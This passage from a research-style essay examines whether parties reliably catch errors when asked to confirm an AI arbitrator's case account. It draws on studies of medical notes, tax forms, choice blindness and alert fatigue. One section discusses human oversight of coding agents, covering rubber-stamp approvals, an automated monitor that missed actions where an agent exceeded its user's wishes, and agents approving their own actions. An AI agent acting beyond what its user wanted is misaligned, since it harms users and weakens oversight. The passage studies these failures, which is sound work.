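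At a checkpoint, the parties can spot an invented fact more easily than an omitted one. If the account states that the owner asked the roofer to return on 15 May, both of them can read the sentence and know whether it is true. The roofer will notice that the storm has been left out only by remembering that the email mentioned it. A missing legal issue is even harder to notice, because that takes some knowledge of the law as well as the facts. The owner may remember that the roofer refused to come back but not know that a fair chance to repair could matter legally.

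AI checkers also have more difficulty detecting omissions than additions or alterations. In their companion paper, Fox and colleagues planted one error in each of 500 clinical notes and tested eight ways of asking a model to find it. The model scored the flawed note below the correct version in 79–94% of pairs when the error was an addition or alteration, but in only 50–63% when it was an omission. Guessing would give 50%. Models did better when they first listed the facts in the transcript and then looked for each one in the note, but the best method still flagged only 36.9% of the notes with omissions.

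A correct conclusion can make an omission harder to notice. In *TriBench-Ko* (2026), a test based on Korean court work, a small model accepted a summary that correctly reported a mortgage contract as void. The summary left out the evidence for that finding and the Supreme Court's reasons for rejecting the lower court's view.

People may be better than models at catching omissions. Fox and colleagues cite an experiment by Biro and colleagues (2025) in which physicians caught planted omissions about as often as other errors. But a first-time litigant lacks the physicians' experience.

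The hardest omissions to detect were those where the missing fact still appeared elsewhere in the note. Both of the methods that worked best in the companion paper failed to detect them. The owner's misfiled photograph is an example, because it is missing only from the issue it would decide.

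## Which errors the affected parties can find

Some mistakes in an account are consistent with every document in the file, and only a party can catch them. Suppose the roofer's papers include a delivery note for 40 boards, and the AI writes that the crew replaced 40 rotten boards. The crew actually replaced 30 and sent the other 10 back to the supplier. An arbitrator who compared the account with the papers would find nothing wrong, but the roofer would spot the mistake at once.

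Patients report similar mistakes in medical notes. Bell, Delbanco and colleagues (2020), in *Frequency and Types of Patient-Reported Errors in Electronic Health Record Ambulatory Care*, asked American patients about the notes clinicians wrote after their appointments. One patient, a pianist, had seen the doctor about hand pain that the note didn't mention. Another had been sober for six years but was recorded as a social drinker. Others read about physical examinations that they said had never taken place. Another clinician reading those notes would have had no reason to doubt them. The rest of the record would not always show whether the patient or the note was right, because patients may describe things that no clinician ever wrote down.

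The affected parties also have more reason than anyone else to look for errors. One patient in the survey noticed that the summary of a pathology report listed two cancerous lymph nodes, while the full report listed three. The doctor had read only the summary, and the third node changed the treatment options. Anyone with access to the file could have compared the two, but the patient had the most to lose. A patient in *What Patients Value About Reading Visit Notes*, an interview-style study of patients' own comments, likewise valued the notes as a way to "catch errors".

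### Which errors survive when one side reads, and when both do

A party has reason to correct mistakes that hurt it and to keep quiet about those that help it, as with the misfiled photograph. The roofer gains nothing by mentioning the ten boards that were returned, because 40 boards make the $9,000 bill look more reasonable. A mistake like that survives unless the other side can recognise it.

The table is written from the roofer's point of view. It assumes that both sides read carefully, recognise any mistake about facts they know, and speak up only when doing so benefits them.

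| Mistake in the account | Effect on the roofer | Can the owner recognise it? | If only the roofer reviews | If both review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One of the two $9,000 invoices is missing | Hurts | Yes, the owner received both | Roofer corrects it | Roofer corrects it |
| The crew left at noon on the last day, when they really stayed until five | Hurts | No, the owner was away | Roofer corrects it | Roofer corrects it |
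| The photograph of the leak is under the wrong issue | Helps | Yes, the owner filed it | Survives | Owner corrects it |
| The crew replaced 40 boards, when they really replaced 30 | Helps | No, the owner never saw the boards | Survives | Survives |

If only the roofer reads the account, the photograph and the boards both stay wrong. If only the owner reads it, the owner corrects the photograph and the other three mistakes remain. If both read it, only the mistake about the boards remains. So a checkpoint with two opposed readers should do much better than one with a single reader, but it still misses any mistake visible only to the side that benefits from it.

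The assumptions overstate how much the parties notice, since the owner may well miss the photograph's heading. They also understate how willing parties are to correct mistakes that favor them. Some will do so because they are honest, and others because they expect the opponent to raise the mistake and don't want to look evasive to the arbitrator.

The table also leaves out false corrections. If the account correctly records that the roofer refused to come back, the roofer has a reason to dispute it. Because parties may lie, truthful corrections are also harder to believe. When the roofer says that the crew stayed until five, the arbitrator has only the roofer's word against the report of the owner's tenant and can't tell whether the roofer is lying. A correction is therefore most useful when it points to something others can check, such as a time sheet.

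Many public decisions have only one affected party to ask. When a benefits office shows a claimant its account of the case, the claimant is the only reader with first-hand knowledge, since the caseworker has only the same file. If claimants correct the mistakes that hurt them and leave some of those that help, decisions will shift in their favor on average. An office might accept this if it thinks wrongly refusing a benefit is worse than overpaying one. But it could not treat a claimant's confirmation as evidence that the account contains no mistakes in the claimant's favor.

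### How many mistakes people find in their own records

In 2017, Bell and colleagues invited 136,815 patients at three American health systems to take a survey about mistakes in their medical notes, and 29,656 (21.7%) responded. Of the 22,889 who had read at least one note in the past year and answered the questions about mistakes, 21.1% had found something they thought was wrong, not counting spelling and typing errors, and another 13.1% were unsure. Among the patients who reported a mistake, 42.3% called the worst one serious, including 9.9% who called it very serious. The researchers did not check these reports against the records.

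Of patients who had read four or more notes, 27% had found a mistake, compared with 9.9% of those who had read only one. Parties to a dispute usually get one account, so the lower figure may be the better guide. But a roofer with $40,000 at stake has more reason to read closely than a patient after a routine appointment.

Results from other patient surveys vary widely. *Assessment of Patients' Ability to Review Electronic Health Record Information* found that 12.4% of 210 patients had found errors, and in *Patients' Willingness and Ability to Identify and Respond to Errors*, 17.8% of 445 had. *Experiences from patients in mental healthcare accessing their electronic health records* surveyed 6,157 patients in Estonia, Finland, Norway and Sweden, of whom 47.9% reported errors and 35.5% reported omissions. About a third had also felt offended by something in their records, so some of the "errors"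 were probably disagreements with a clinician's judgement. Objections at a checkpoint would be ambiguous in the same way, since a party may object because the AI misread the documents or only because they dislike what the documents say.

None of these percentages is a catch rate, because nobody knows how many mistakes the records contained. The survey of 210 patients could not measure the real error rate because of patient privacy. The true catch rate may be low. Fox and colleagues found at least one material discrepancy in every clinician-written note that they compared with a transcript. If the notes in the American survey were at all similar, most readers either missed mistakes or saw them and didn't think them worth calling mistakes. Yet 80.5% of those readers were confident or very confident that they could find mistakes in their notes.

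Credit reports offer a better test, because someone other than the consumer had to respond to each complaint. These reports list a person's debts and payments, and lenders use them to decide whom to lend to and at what price. Congress ordered a study in which the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, had 1,001 consumers review 2,968 of their reports with a study associate who helped them look for errors. The consumers then used the ordinary legal procedure to dispute the suspected errors. After the credit agencies replied, the researchers compared the old reports with the new ones.

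Claims Journal's *Five Percent of Consumers Had Credit Report Errors* (2013) reports that 26% of consumers found a mistake and 21% asked for a change and got one (the FTC's abstract rounds this to 20%). According to the abstract, 13% of all consumers saw their credit score change, and for 5% the errors might have affected whether they could borrow or on what terms. Four out of five consumers who filed a dispute got some change to a report. A credit agency may alter an entry without establishing who was right, but a change made after a dispute is still much closer to confirmation of an error than anything in the patient surveys.

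A large share of the real mistakes that consumers found made little difference. At a checkpoint, too, a tally of corrections would count a misspelt name the same as a misplaced photograph. The study also covers only mistakes that consumers chose to dispute, so it offers little information about mistakes in their favor, such as a missed payment left off a report, which they had no reason to mention.

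### Whether people correct mistakes that help them

Prefilled tax returns are closer to the roofer's case with the boards. A tax office fills in what it has learned from employers or banks, and the taxpayer checks the form. Sometimes the office's income figure is too low and only the taxpayer knows, so the taxpayer may be tempted to leave it uncorrected.

Fonseca and Grimshaw, in *Do Behavioral Nudges in Prepopulated Tax Forms Affect Compliance* (2017), tested this online with 554 British taxpayers. Each participant received an imaginary taxpayer's income and expenses and had to file that person's return. Participants kept the income left after a 40% tax. They faced at most a 10% chance of an audit, and a fine of half of any unpaid tax. The true self-employment income was 52,300 units of an experimental currency, from two payments. The researchers left one payment out on some forms and counted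 one twice on others. Accepting either mistake shifted roughly £5 between the participant and the imaginary tax office.

When the mistake helped participants, about a third kept the wrong figure, just over half corrected it fully, and the rest raised it part of the way. Those shares come from an earlier version of the paper, Fonseca and Grimshaw's *Does Using Behavioural Prompts in Pre-Populated Tax Forms Affect Compliance* (2015). When the mistake hurt participants, 40% (35 people) overpaid, including 28 who left the wrong figure untouched. Those 28 were also about a third of all the participants the mistake hurt.

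In this experiment, participants left mistakes that cost them money uncorrected about as often as mistakes that earned them money. This casts doubt on the idea that parties reliably correct errors that hurt them. Participants could see the true figures, and the instructions made clear that declaring too much could not raise their pay. Some probably did not compare the form with the profile, or trusted the form more. A party that stays silent at a checkpoint about a mistake in its favor is therefore not necessarily doing so for tactical reasons.

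Participants did act out of self-interest elsewhere on the form. Of the 43 who underpaid when the form left out income, only 15 accepted the low figure but answered honestly otherwise. The other 28 cheated more actively, for example in boxes that the researchers had left blank. Fonseca and Grimshaw suggest that participants may have taken the wrong figure as a sign of incompetence and so of further chances to evade. An AI's account could have a similar side effect, because each party can see from it what the system has missed. If the account omits the storm, for example, the owner learns that the system has missed the roofer's best defence and can word any comments to avoid bringing it up.

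In another experiment, the direction of the mistake did matter. Participants in *How choice architecture can promote and undermine tax compliance* filed the most accurate returns on correctly prefilled forms, followed by blank forms, forms that overstated what they owed, and forms that understated it. Requiring some participants to confirm that each amount was accurate improved compliance only on the forms that overstated what they owed. If parties to a dispute behave the same way, asking them to confirm an account line by line will reveal more of the mistakes that hurt them, but no more of those that help them.

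People probably find it easier to leave a false statement alone than to write one. Doxey, Lawson and Stinson (2021), in *The Effects of Prefilled Tax Returns on Taxpayer Compliance*, ran two online experiments on an American proposal to prefill tax returns. They found that prefilling can lower compliance compared with returns people complete themselves, and they attribute this to the same reluctance to write a false statement. A roofer who would never write a false "40 boards" in a sworn statement might still let it stand if the AI had written it.

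Evidence from real tax returns suggests that omissions are a separate problem. In the mid-1990s, Finland gave some taxpayers partly prefilled returns, which they had to send back only if something was wrong or missing, while others still had to complete the whole form. Kotakorpi and Laamanen found that taxpayers with prefilled returns reported less of the income that the tax office had not filled in, which saved them money. But they also claimed fewer of the deductions it had not filled in, which cost them money. People seem to have treated the printed items as the complete list. The owner could do the same with a list of issues, and never ask why the roofer's refusal to come back is not on it.

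None of these tax studies gave the form to an opponent with separate knowledge of the facts. Their results are relevant to a benefits claimant who checks an account alone, but they cannot show how many favorable mistakes would remain if the roofer and the owner both read the same account. In theory, the main advantage of a two-sided checkpoint is that each party can catch mistakes that favor the other, but this still needs to be tested with real opponents.

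### Who checks, and who does not

The ability to find mistakes is unequal. Among the patients surveyed by Bell and colleagues, 25.6% of those with a master's degree or doctorate had found a mistake in their notes, compared with 12.0% of those with a high school education or less. When the researchers adjusted for age, health, the number of notes read and other differences, patients with a high school education or less were 43% less likely to report a serious mistake than those with a four-year degree. Patients who mainly spoke a language other than English or Spanish at home were 40% less likely to do so than English speakers. Clinicians probably don't write more accurate notes about people with less schooling or less English, so the gap more likely reflects who can spot a mistake and who feels able to call it one.

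Professional knowledge helps patients find errors too. Of the patients who worked in health care, 30.9% had found a mistake, against 19.4% of the others. Health care workers know what a note should contain, much as a lawyer knows which issues a claim raises, and a party without a lawyer lacks that advantage. The real differences may be wider than those in the survey, because it reached only patients who had logged on to an online portal, and four-fifths of the readers were white.

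People in fair or poor health were almost twice as likely to report a serious mistake as healthier patients. Sicker patients may have more complicated records, which leave more room for mistakes, but they also have more to lose. Even people with a lot to lose don't always respond, though. In 2022 the Dutch tax office fined about 79,000 people who had not filed a return and had ignored two reminders, and sent them estimated bills, according to DutchNews' *Tax office criticised for overestimating income for late payers*. Only 14,000 then sent in a return, and the office had overestimated the income of 90% of them. Their estimated bills averaged €12,609, more than three times what they owed. People with inflated bills had the most reason to reply, so the other 65,000 may have had fairer estimates. But some of them probably paid too much because they never opened the letter, couldn't understand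 it or couldn't face it.

Consumers seem much more likely to get errors corrected when they have help. About a fifth of the consumers in the FTC study, who each had an associate to help them, disputed an error and got a change. Only 1.3–3.9% of all consumers file a dispute, according to a 2012 paper by the US consumer finance regulator. The credit industry cites that range as reassurance in PR Newswire's *FTC Report Confirms Credit Reports Are Accurate*. The two measures are not strictly comparable, because the study also gave people a reason to look for errors. Even so, the gap makes a low number of complaints poor evidence that records are accurate.

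People who find a mistake often don't report it. *Adolescent and parental proxy online record access*, a review of research on young people's medical records, describes a survey in which 64% of the adolescents who had found an error did nothing about it. In another study, 56% of the parents who found errors in a child's record told the clinician. Neither group had an obvious reason to want the record to stay wrong, but those who didn't report errors may have thought them trivial or not known whom to tell.

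As the merged invoices and the misfiled photograph showed, correcting only one side's mistakes can make an award worse. Unequal legal help can do the same even when both sides read the account. In a dispute between a construction company with lawyers and a sole trader without any, the account might contain ten mistakes worth $1,000 each, five against each side, so they cancel out. If the company corrects four of its five and the trader corrects one, only five mistakes remain, but the award is now $3,000 too favorable to the company. The operator would record five successful corrections. Giving the trader someone to go through the account with, as the consumers in the credit study had, would address the problem more directly than a longer deadline.

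Some people affected by the decision never see the account. The AI Arbitrator takes only disputes between two parties, so neither the owner's tenant nor a subcontractor who fitted the flashing would receive a copy. A child depends on a parent to notice and report a mistake, and a relative whose illness appears in a patient's family history may not know the note exists.

Opposing parties may both leave an error uncorrected when it harms someone who isn't asked to confirm the account, because their interests can coincide. If the account wrongly says that the subcontractor fitted the flashing badly, the owner has a stronger claim against the roofer, and the roofer can pass the bill to the subcontractor. Both might confirm the statement, and the subcontractor would learn of it only when the roofer demanded payment.

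## When people approve without checking

Parties can catch mistakes in an account only if they read it. The best recent measurement of how closely people read before they approve comes from the approval prompts of Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) describes an experiment in which one of the prompts was for a dangerous command.

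### One dangerous command among many safe ones

A research vendor paid 1,053 professional testers to do coding work in an environment built for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused. An automated check, in which an AI model reviews each command before it runs, blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%). The testers refused six of the 116 commands it let through.

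Refusals fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Tiredness or boredom probably explains much of the fall. But Anthropic does not report how the vendor decided when to show the dangerous command, and testers who approve everything quickly would also get through more prompts. Some of the fall may therefore come from these testers making up a larger share of those who reached 50 prompts.

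Unlike a party, the testers had nothing to lose if a file was destroyed, because they were not working on their own projects. But people usually take more care when they know someone is evaluating them. The planted command was also visible on the screen, unlike an omission from an account.

Anthropic had a reason to publish an unflattering figure for human review, because the same article announced that the automated check would replace most approval prompts by default on several of its plans. In the blog post *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, the developer Willison (2026) accepts that "confirmation fatigue is real" but wants independent confirmation of a separate claim, that the check protects users from malicious instructions hidden in material the agent reads. The check also does worse on some tests. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that it missed 17%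 of 52 real actions in which the agent had gone beyond what its user wanted. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes themselves.

In ordinary use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. A careful user would also approve nearly everything if nearly everything were safe, so this figure alone doesn't show carelessness. It also leaves out the prompts that users have switched off. About 62% of users have at some point bypassed the permission system or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, a 2026 paper, examined 290 reports of file damage and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of these, the user had let the agent approve its own actions, and in 31, the prompt did not make clear what the command would do to the files.

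People who switch prompts off may still be watching the agent. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* describes usage data in which experienced users approved fewer steps by hand but interrupted the agent more often.

The same users who approve 97% of permission prompts reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code proposes, which shows that they don't approve plans by reflex. But the 39% doesn't measure how well they catch bad plans. A user may reject a plan without finding any fault in it, because they prefer another approach or have thought of something new, and nobody planted bad plans to see how many users would catch.

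Plans come less often than permission prompts, describe a whole job in ordinary language, and arrive before the work is done. The data cannot separate the effects of these differences. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) adds that plans and previews of file changes give reviewers the most information, whereas most prompts in commercial products show a raw command on a single line. An account of a case looks more like a plan than a command, but users can judge a plan by what they want, and that doesn't help them judge whether an account is accurate.

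### What an approval is worth

An approval should make a fault less likely, and a short formula shows by how much:

**posterior odds of a fault = prior odds × P(approve | faulty) / P(approve | sound)**

The prior odds are the odds that an item is faulty before anyone reviews it, and the posterior odds are the odds that it is faulty after the reviewer approves it. P(approve | faulty) is the probability that the reviewer approves a faulty item, and P(approve | sound) is the probability that the reviewer approves a sound one. If the reviewer approves faulty and sound items equally often, approval doesn't change the odds of a fault, however long the review takes.

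If 5% of items are faulty, the prior odds of a fault are 5 to 95, or about 0.053. The testers approved 86.4% of the dangerous commands. The 97% approval rate from ordinary use can serve as the rate for sound items, because most ordinary prompts are probably safe. Multiplying 0.053 by 0.864/0.97 gives odds of about 0.047, so approval lowers the risk of a fault from 5% to 4.5%. If reviewers had approved only 20% of the faulty items, the risk would have dropped to about 1.1%. At the 5% refusal rate that testers showed after 50 prompts, it would be 4.9%.

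This is only an illustration, because the two rates come from different people doing different work. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) reports both rates for the same group. Eighty unpaid volunteers each judged 12 requests from an AI agent, half of them unsafe. Those who saw a conventional prompt approved 55.0% of the unsafe requests and 91.7% of the safe ones. At those rates, if 5% of all requests were unsafe, about 3.1% of the approved ones would be. With the best of the four screens in the study, volunteers approved 24.2% of the unsafe requests and 85.8% of the safe ones, which would reduce the unsafe share of approved requests to about 1.5%.

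Even with the conventional prompt, these volunteers refused 45% of the unsafe requests, about three times the share that the Claude Code testers refused. The two groups saw different requests and had different jobs. The volunteers were reviewing requests, half of which were unsafe, while the testers were writing code and met one bad command among many harmless ones. A party reading an account is also there to review, so the volunteers may be the better guide. But people probably check less carefully when faults are rare, so the volunteers' refusal rates may not hold when only one request in twenty is unsafe.

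Refusals are more informative than approvals. If 5% of items are faulty, and reviewers refuse 13.6% of the faulty items and 3% of the sound ones, a refused item has about a 19% chance of being faulty. An arbitrator would therefore learn much more from one objection to an account than from one confirmation.

The formula also shows why confirmation by both parties can be weaker evidence than it seems. A self-interested roofer and an owner who never saw the boards would both confirm the account whether or not it inflated the count of rotten boards. Each party's ratio for this mistake is therefore 1, and their confirmations leave the risk unchanged. The roofer's confirmation also doesn't lower the risk of a misfiled photograph, but the owner's lowers it somewhat if the owner has read the evidence map.

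### Alerts that clinicians override

Hospitals have a much longer record of people dismissing requests from software. When a clinician prescribes two drugs that may interact badly, the prescribing system shows an alert, and the clinician can change the order or override the alert. Overriding an alert, like confirming an account, is the quick way to get past it.

Clinicians override most of these alerts. *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events*, a recent review, cites override rates of 49–96% for drug interaction alerts, with a median of 87%. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* (Alruwaili, Paul-Chima and Nneoma, 2026) puts current rates above 90%. At one Saudi hospital, physicians overrode 6,551 of 7,098 interaction alerts in 2020, or 92.2% (Alanazi, Alalawi and Aldosari, 2023, *An Evaluation of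 Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems*).

The number of alerts is part of the explanation, and researchers call the effect alert fatigue. The review of shared decision support describes research in which clinicians paid less attention to each alert when they received more per patient visit. Alruwaili and colleagues also cite a study in which override rates rose with the volume of alerts. These are associations, and a hospital that shows more alerts may also show worse ones. One academic medical centre introduced a system that produced an average of 48 alerts per admission, and a later review judged 92% of them clinically insignificant. The hospital replaced it with a more selective system, which cut alerts by 75% and which clinicians accepted more readily.

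Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) separate two possible mechanisms of alert fatigue in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*. Overload comes from the amount and complexity of the work, including the effort of telling useful alerts from useless ones. Desensitisation comes from seeing the same alert repeatedly. At a confirmation checkpoint, a single long account can overload a first-time litigant, while desensitisation is more likely in an insurer's lawyer who confirms one every week.

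A high override rate is weaker evidence of inattention than it looks. In the Saudi hospital, the most common reason physicians gave for overriding an alert was "Will Monitor as Recommended" (33%), followed by a promise to adjust the dose as recommended (27.1%). Some physicians may have picked a convenient reason from the menu. But if even half of those who gave these two reasons meant them, many overrides came from people who had read the alert and were following its advice in another way.

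*Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* provides better evidence that clinicians read alerts. It covers 2,361 alerts about patients whose genes slow the breakdown of some common painkillers. Clinicians overrode 60% of the alerts for patients who had already had a drug of this type, but only about 4% for the other patients. There would be no such gap if they had dismissed every alert unread. They probably judged that a patient who had taken the drug without trouble could take it again, though that judgement may not have been sound.

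Override rates are not always high. *The Reasons for Physicians and Pharmacists’ Acceptance of Clinical Support Systems* examined another Saudi sample of 46,212 medication alerts, in which physicians overrode only 22–29%, depending on the type of visit. The most common alerts were for excessive single doses and severe drug interactions, which physicians may take more seriously than frequent minor warnings.

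### Confirming one's own words

A party has an advantage over the testers and clinicians because much of the account describes what the party said or did. But in psychology experiments, people often fail to notice when someone else has changed their statements, an effect called choice blindness.

*Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children* describes the original experiment, in which participants chose the more attractive of two faces. The experimenter then used a card trick to hand them the photograph they had rejected and asked why they had picked it. Participants missed 87% of the swaps at the time. Some justified their choice with features that only the rejected face had.

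People miss changes to their moral views as well as to opinions that are easy to give up, such as those about faces. In *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012) asked 160 people in a park to rate 12 moral statements on a nine-point scale. A hidden paper slip then reversed some of the statements while leaving the ratings in place. Someone who had agreed that the government should be forbidden to monitor email on a large scale now appeared to agree that it should be allowed to. Participants then read several of their answers aloud, including two that had been reversed, and explained them. They noticed only 47% of the reversals, even counting those they mentioned only afterwards. 69% of participants accepted at least one reversal, and they often argued fluently for the opposite of their original view. People noticed more reversals when their opinions were stronger,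 but they still missed 31% of those on statements they had rated at the end of the scale.

Witness accounts are closer to a legal dispute. Stille, Norin and Sikström (2017), in *Self-delivered misinformation*, showed 54 volunteers a film of a kidnapping and had them mark how far they agreed with 20 statements about it, such as that the older man wore glasses. An experimenter then secretly altered three of each person's answers. Participants accepted 39% of the alterations, and 72% accepted at least one. Most of those who objected blamed themselves, saying they had misread the statement or marked the wrong end of the scale. Only eight people suspected tampering. A roofer who sees $31,000 in the account might similarly wonder whether the original filing was wrong.

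Accepting a false version also changed what people later reported. When Stille and colleagues asked about the film again, 68% of the answers whose alterations participants had accepted moved toward the altered version. Only 19% of the answers that had not been altered changed at all. The second questionnaire came minutes after the first, so some participants may have wanted to seem consistent. Still, a party that confirms a wrong account may become less reliable in reporting what happened, and so less likely to correct the mistake later.

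In the most recent experiment, *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) asked 50 online workers to compare pairs of AI answers and choose the better one. Four times per worker, the next page labeled the rejected answer as the one the worker had selected. The workers missed 91% of these swaps, and 39 of the 50 missed all four. At that point they could not see the two answers side by side, and they had no personal knowledge of the subject.

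A review of the legal implications, Cochran, Greenspan and colleagues (2018), in *(Choice) Blind Justice*, covers two other cases that matter here. Over half of the participants in one experiment failed to notice when researchers swapped the suspect they had picked from a line-up. In another, researchers altered people's answers about their own past misconduct, so that someone who had "never" shoplifted now "sometimes" did. People missed about 15% of these changes on the same day and 36% when they saw the answers a week later. (Stille and colleagues give a figure of 10% for the same research.)

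| What the researchers changed | Changes that people missed |
|---|---|
| Which of two AI answers they preferred (Wu) | 91% |
| Which of two faces they preferred (the original experiment) | 87% at the time |
| Moral opinions (Hall and colleagues) | 53% |
| Which suspect they picked from a line-up (Cochran and colleagues) | Over half |
| What they saw in a film (Stille and colleagues) | 39% |
| Their own past misconduct (Cochran and colleagues) | About 15% the same day, 36% after a week |

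People seem to miss fewer changes when the text concerns facts they remember well, and fewest when it accuses them of something. This ranking is only rough because the studies measured detection differently.

Attempts to repeat these findings have had mixed results. In the experiments that Stille and colleagues review, people who had met two strangers in the street missed 41% of swapped photographs, but people who had watched filmed crimes missed 6% or none. Earlier Swedish research found that altering people's political answers shifted their voting intentions. *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions* (Rieznik, Moscovich and colleagues, 2017) found no such shift in Argentina. Its participants were also less confident about altered answers than about unaltered ones, even when they had not noticed the change. People may therefore sense that something is wrong without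 being able to say what.

All these experimenters hid or removed the original answers, whereas a party can compare the account with its own papers, which should help a good deal if it does so. But many mistakes in AI accounts are subtler than a reversed opinion, such as confusing "the flashing looked loose" with "the flashing was loose". In the kidnapping study, the alterations that people missed were smaller on average than the ones they corrected.

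Police statements come closest to a party confirming what somebody else has written on its behalf. In Britain, an officer usually interviews a witness, writes the statement and has the witness sign it as accurate. In *From Verbal Account to Written Evidence* (2022), Milne, Nunan and colleagues compared 15 signed statements from real investigations with transcripts of the interviews. All 15 contained errors. One left out about half of the details, and 13 included things the witness had never said, such as "There were no obstructions to my view." One witness who couldn't hear what people were saying signed a statement containing the words "I recall the conversation".

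The sample is small, and most of the cases were thefts. The researchers also did not measure how carefully the witnesses read, or what they had corrected before signing. Some witnesses may have noticed an error but signed anyway, because they thought it trivial or did not want to argue with a police officer. The reason makes little difference to an arbitrator who later relies on the signature.

### Frequency, stakes, length and ownership

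Parties see an account once or a few times, so they should avoid the decline in attention that the Claude Code testers showed over 50 prompts. But asking rarely does not ensure close attention, since testers early in a session still refused only about 17% of the dangerous commands. Companies and law firms that confirm accounts every week may also become less attentive, as the testers did. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests that repeated approvals can reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to keep moving rather than growing trust.

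High stakes don't reliably make people check what they approve, particularly when the harm would fall on someone else. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents, and 64% said they often approved at least one type of action without close review. The 65 who worked on safety-critical systems, where a failure could hurt people or disrupt operations, reported doing so more often than other developers for six of the seven types. Among developers aware of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved something without close review, compared with 43% of the rest. This may be because heavy users both hear of more incidents and approve more, although the gap remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents.

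Stakes probably make people check when they can see from the text how a mistake could hurt them. The experiment on past misconduct suggests that stakes can make a difference, but the danger of a false "sometimes" next to "shoplifting" is obvious. A party's own money is at stake here, which should also encourage checking, but the heading above the owner's photograph doesn't make the risk obvious. People can leave even a costly mistake uncorrected, as they did with the prefilled tax forms.

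There is little evidence on how the length of an account affects checking. In the developer survey, 55% found large changes hard to review, and 69% agreed that line-by-line reading could not keep up with the code agents produce. But Hossain and colleagues found no such effect on people's behavior. Volunteers who read a full log of the agent's steps approved 20 of 60 unsafe requests after 12-step tasks and 19 of 60 after shorter ones. Those numbers are small, though, and twelve steps is short compared with a construction file. Brevity doesn't guarantee attention either, since Claude Code's users approve single commands far more readily than whole plans. A two-page account that a party can understand is probably better than a long one, but a two-line account would leave the party with almost nothing to check.

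Ownership can make people more careful or less. They are good at noticing errors in facts about themselves, such as their own conduct, but bad at noticing errors in text presented as already theirs. An AI summary headed "Your claim" contains such facts but is presented as the roofer's own text, so the roofer may skim it as something already written. The roofer probably reads the opponent's version of events more closely. People who take responsibility for one text also don't necessarily check the next. Of the developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% still often approved some type of action without close review, only slightly fewer than the 67% of other developers. But those who inspected the exact changes to the code were less likely to approve several of the riskier types of action unread. Wu and colleagues suggest that inspecting the changes gives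 people something concrete to check, and a confirmation request can be designed to do the same for a party.

Delay may reduce the advantage of knowing the facts. If everyone uses the full time allowed under the AI Arbitrator's rules, a claimant first sees the shared narrative at least four weeks after filing its opening submission. In the misconduct experiments, a one-week delay more than doubled the share of changes that people missed in their own answers.

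## Ways of asking that make people check

A confirmation request can require anything from one click to a page of writing. The table shows five ways to ask the owner in the roofing dispute to check the same account, starting with the one that takes the least work. The times are guesses for a file of about twenty documents.

| Request | What the owner has to do | Chance of finding the misfiled photograph | Owner's time |
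|---|---|---|---|
| One button | Click "Confirm" under the whole account | Low, because the owner need not open the evidence map | Seconds, or 15 minutes with careful reading |
| Claim-by-claim confirmation | Tick each claim, issue and exhibit | Better, unless the owner ticks straight down the list | 5–25 minutes |
| A question that needs an answer | Name the document that best shows the roofer's work caused the leaks, and the issue it appears under | Good, because the owner has to find the photograph to answer | 10–20 minutes |
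| The owner's own restatement | Write down each claim and its proof before seeing the account | Good, if someone then compares the two versions | 30–60 minutes |
| Two rival accounts | Decide which version is right wherever they differ | Good if only one version misfiles the photograph, poor if both do | 30–60 minutes |

### Buttons and tick boxes

A single button doesn't help a party decide what to check. Splitting the account into items does, but it also requires more clicks. For *Waypoint*, Felder, Cena and Chen (2026) interviewed ten software practitioners about the plans that coding agents write before starting work. Six said they skimmed the plans, limited their time on them or passed straight through, and five had accepted plans they didn't fully understand. One said repeated confirmations had trained them to press "Enter, Enter, Enter, yes, yes, yes".

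The researchers therefore left compulsory confirmations out of the review tool they built. Its users can reject any assumption in a plan, and the tool treats the rest as accepted. That is convenient for a programmer who can still change the code later. At a party-confirmation checkpoint, the same rule would mean that if the owner did not notice the photograph's heading, they would be treated as having agreed with it.

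Tick boxes can also mislead if the AI fills them in. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026), 12 employees of a large technology company judged answers that an agent had researched on the web. One screen showed a log of the agent's steps. The other also listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, with links to the evidence and a green tick beside each requirement the agent had treated as met in its own reasoning.

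With the list, participants judged 77% of the answers correctly, up from 73% without it. Judging by the published averages, the whole gain came from rejecting fewer correct answers, because participants caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with or without the list. They caught them faster with the list, but they also became more confident about the wrong answers they accepted (4.8 out of 7, up from 3.6). An evidence map with a tick beside every exhibit might similarly reassure the owner without making the misplaced photograph easier to spot.

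Claim-by-claim confirmation may also do little about mistakes that help the person confirming, as one of the tax experiments suggested.

### Questions that need an answer

A cognitive forcing function is a design that makes people think before they can continue. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, tested several on 214 online workers. For each of five writing tasks, such as summarising a news article, an AI tool gave the worker a short plan and a draft. In three of the tasks, the researchers planted an error in the plan and carried it through to the draft. One plan had a wrong step, one lacked a step and one had irrelevant steps.

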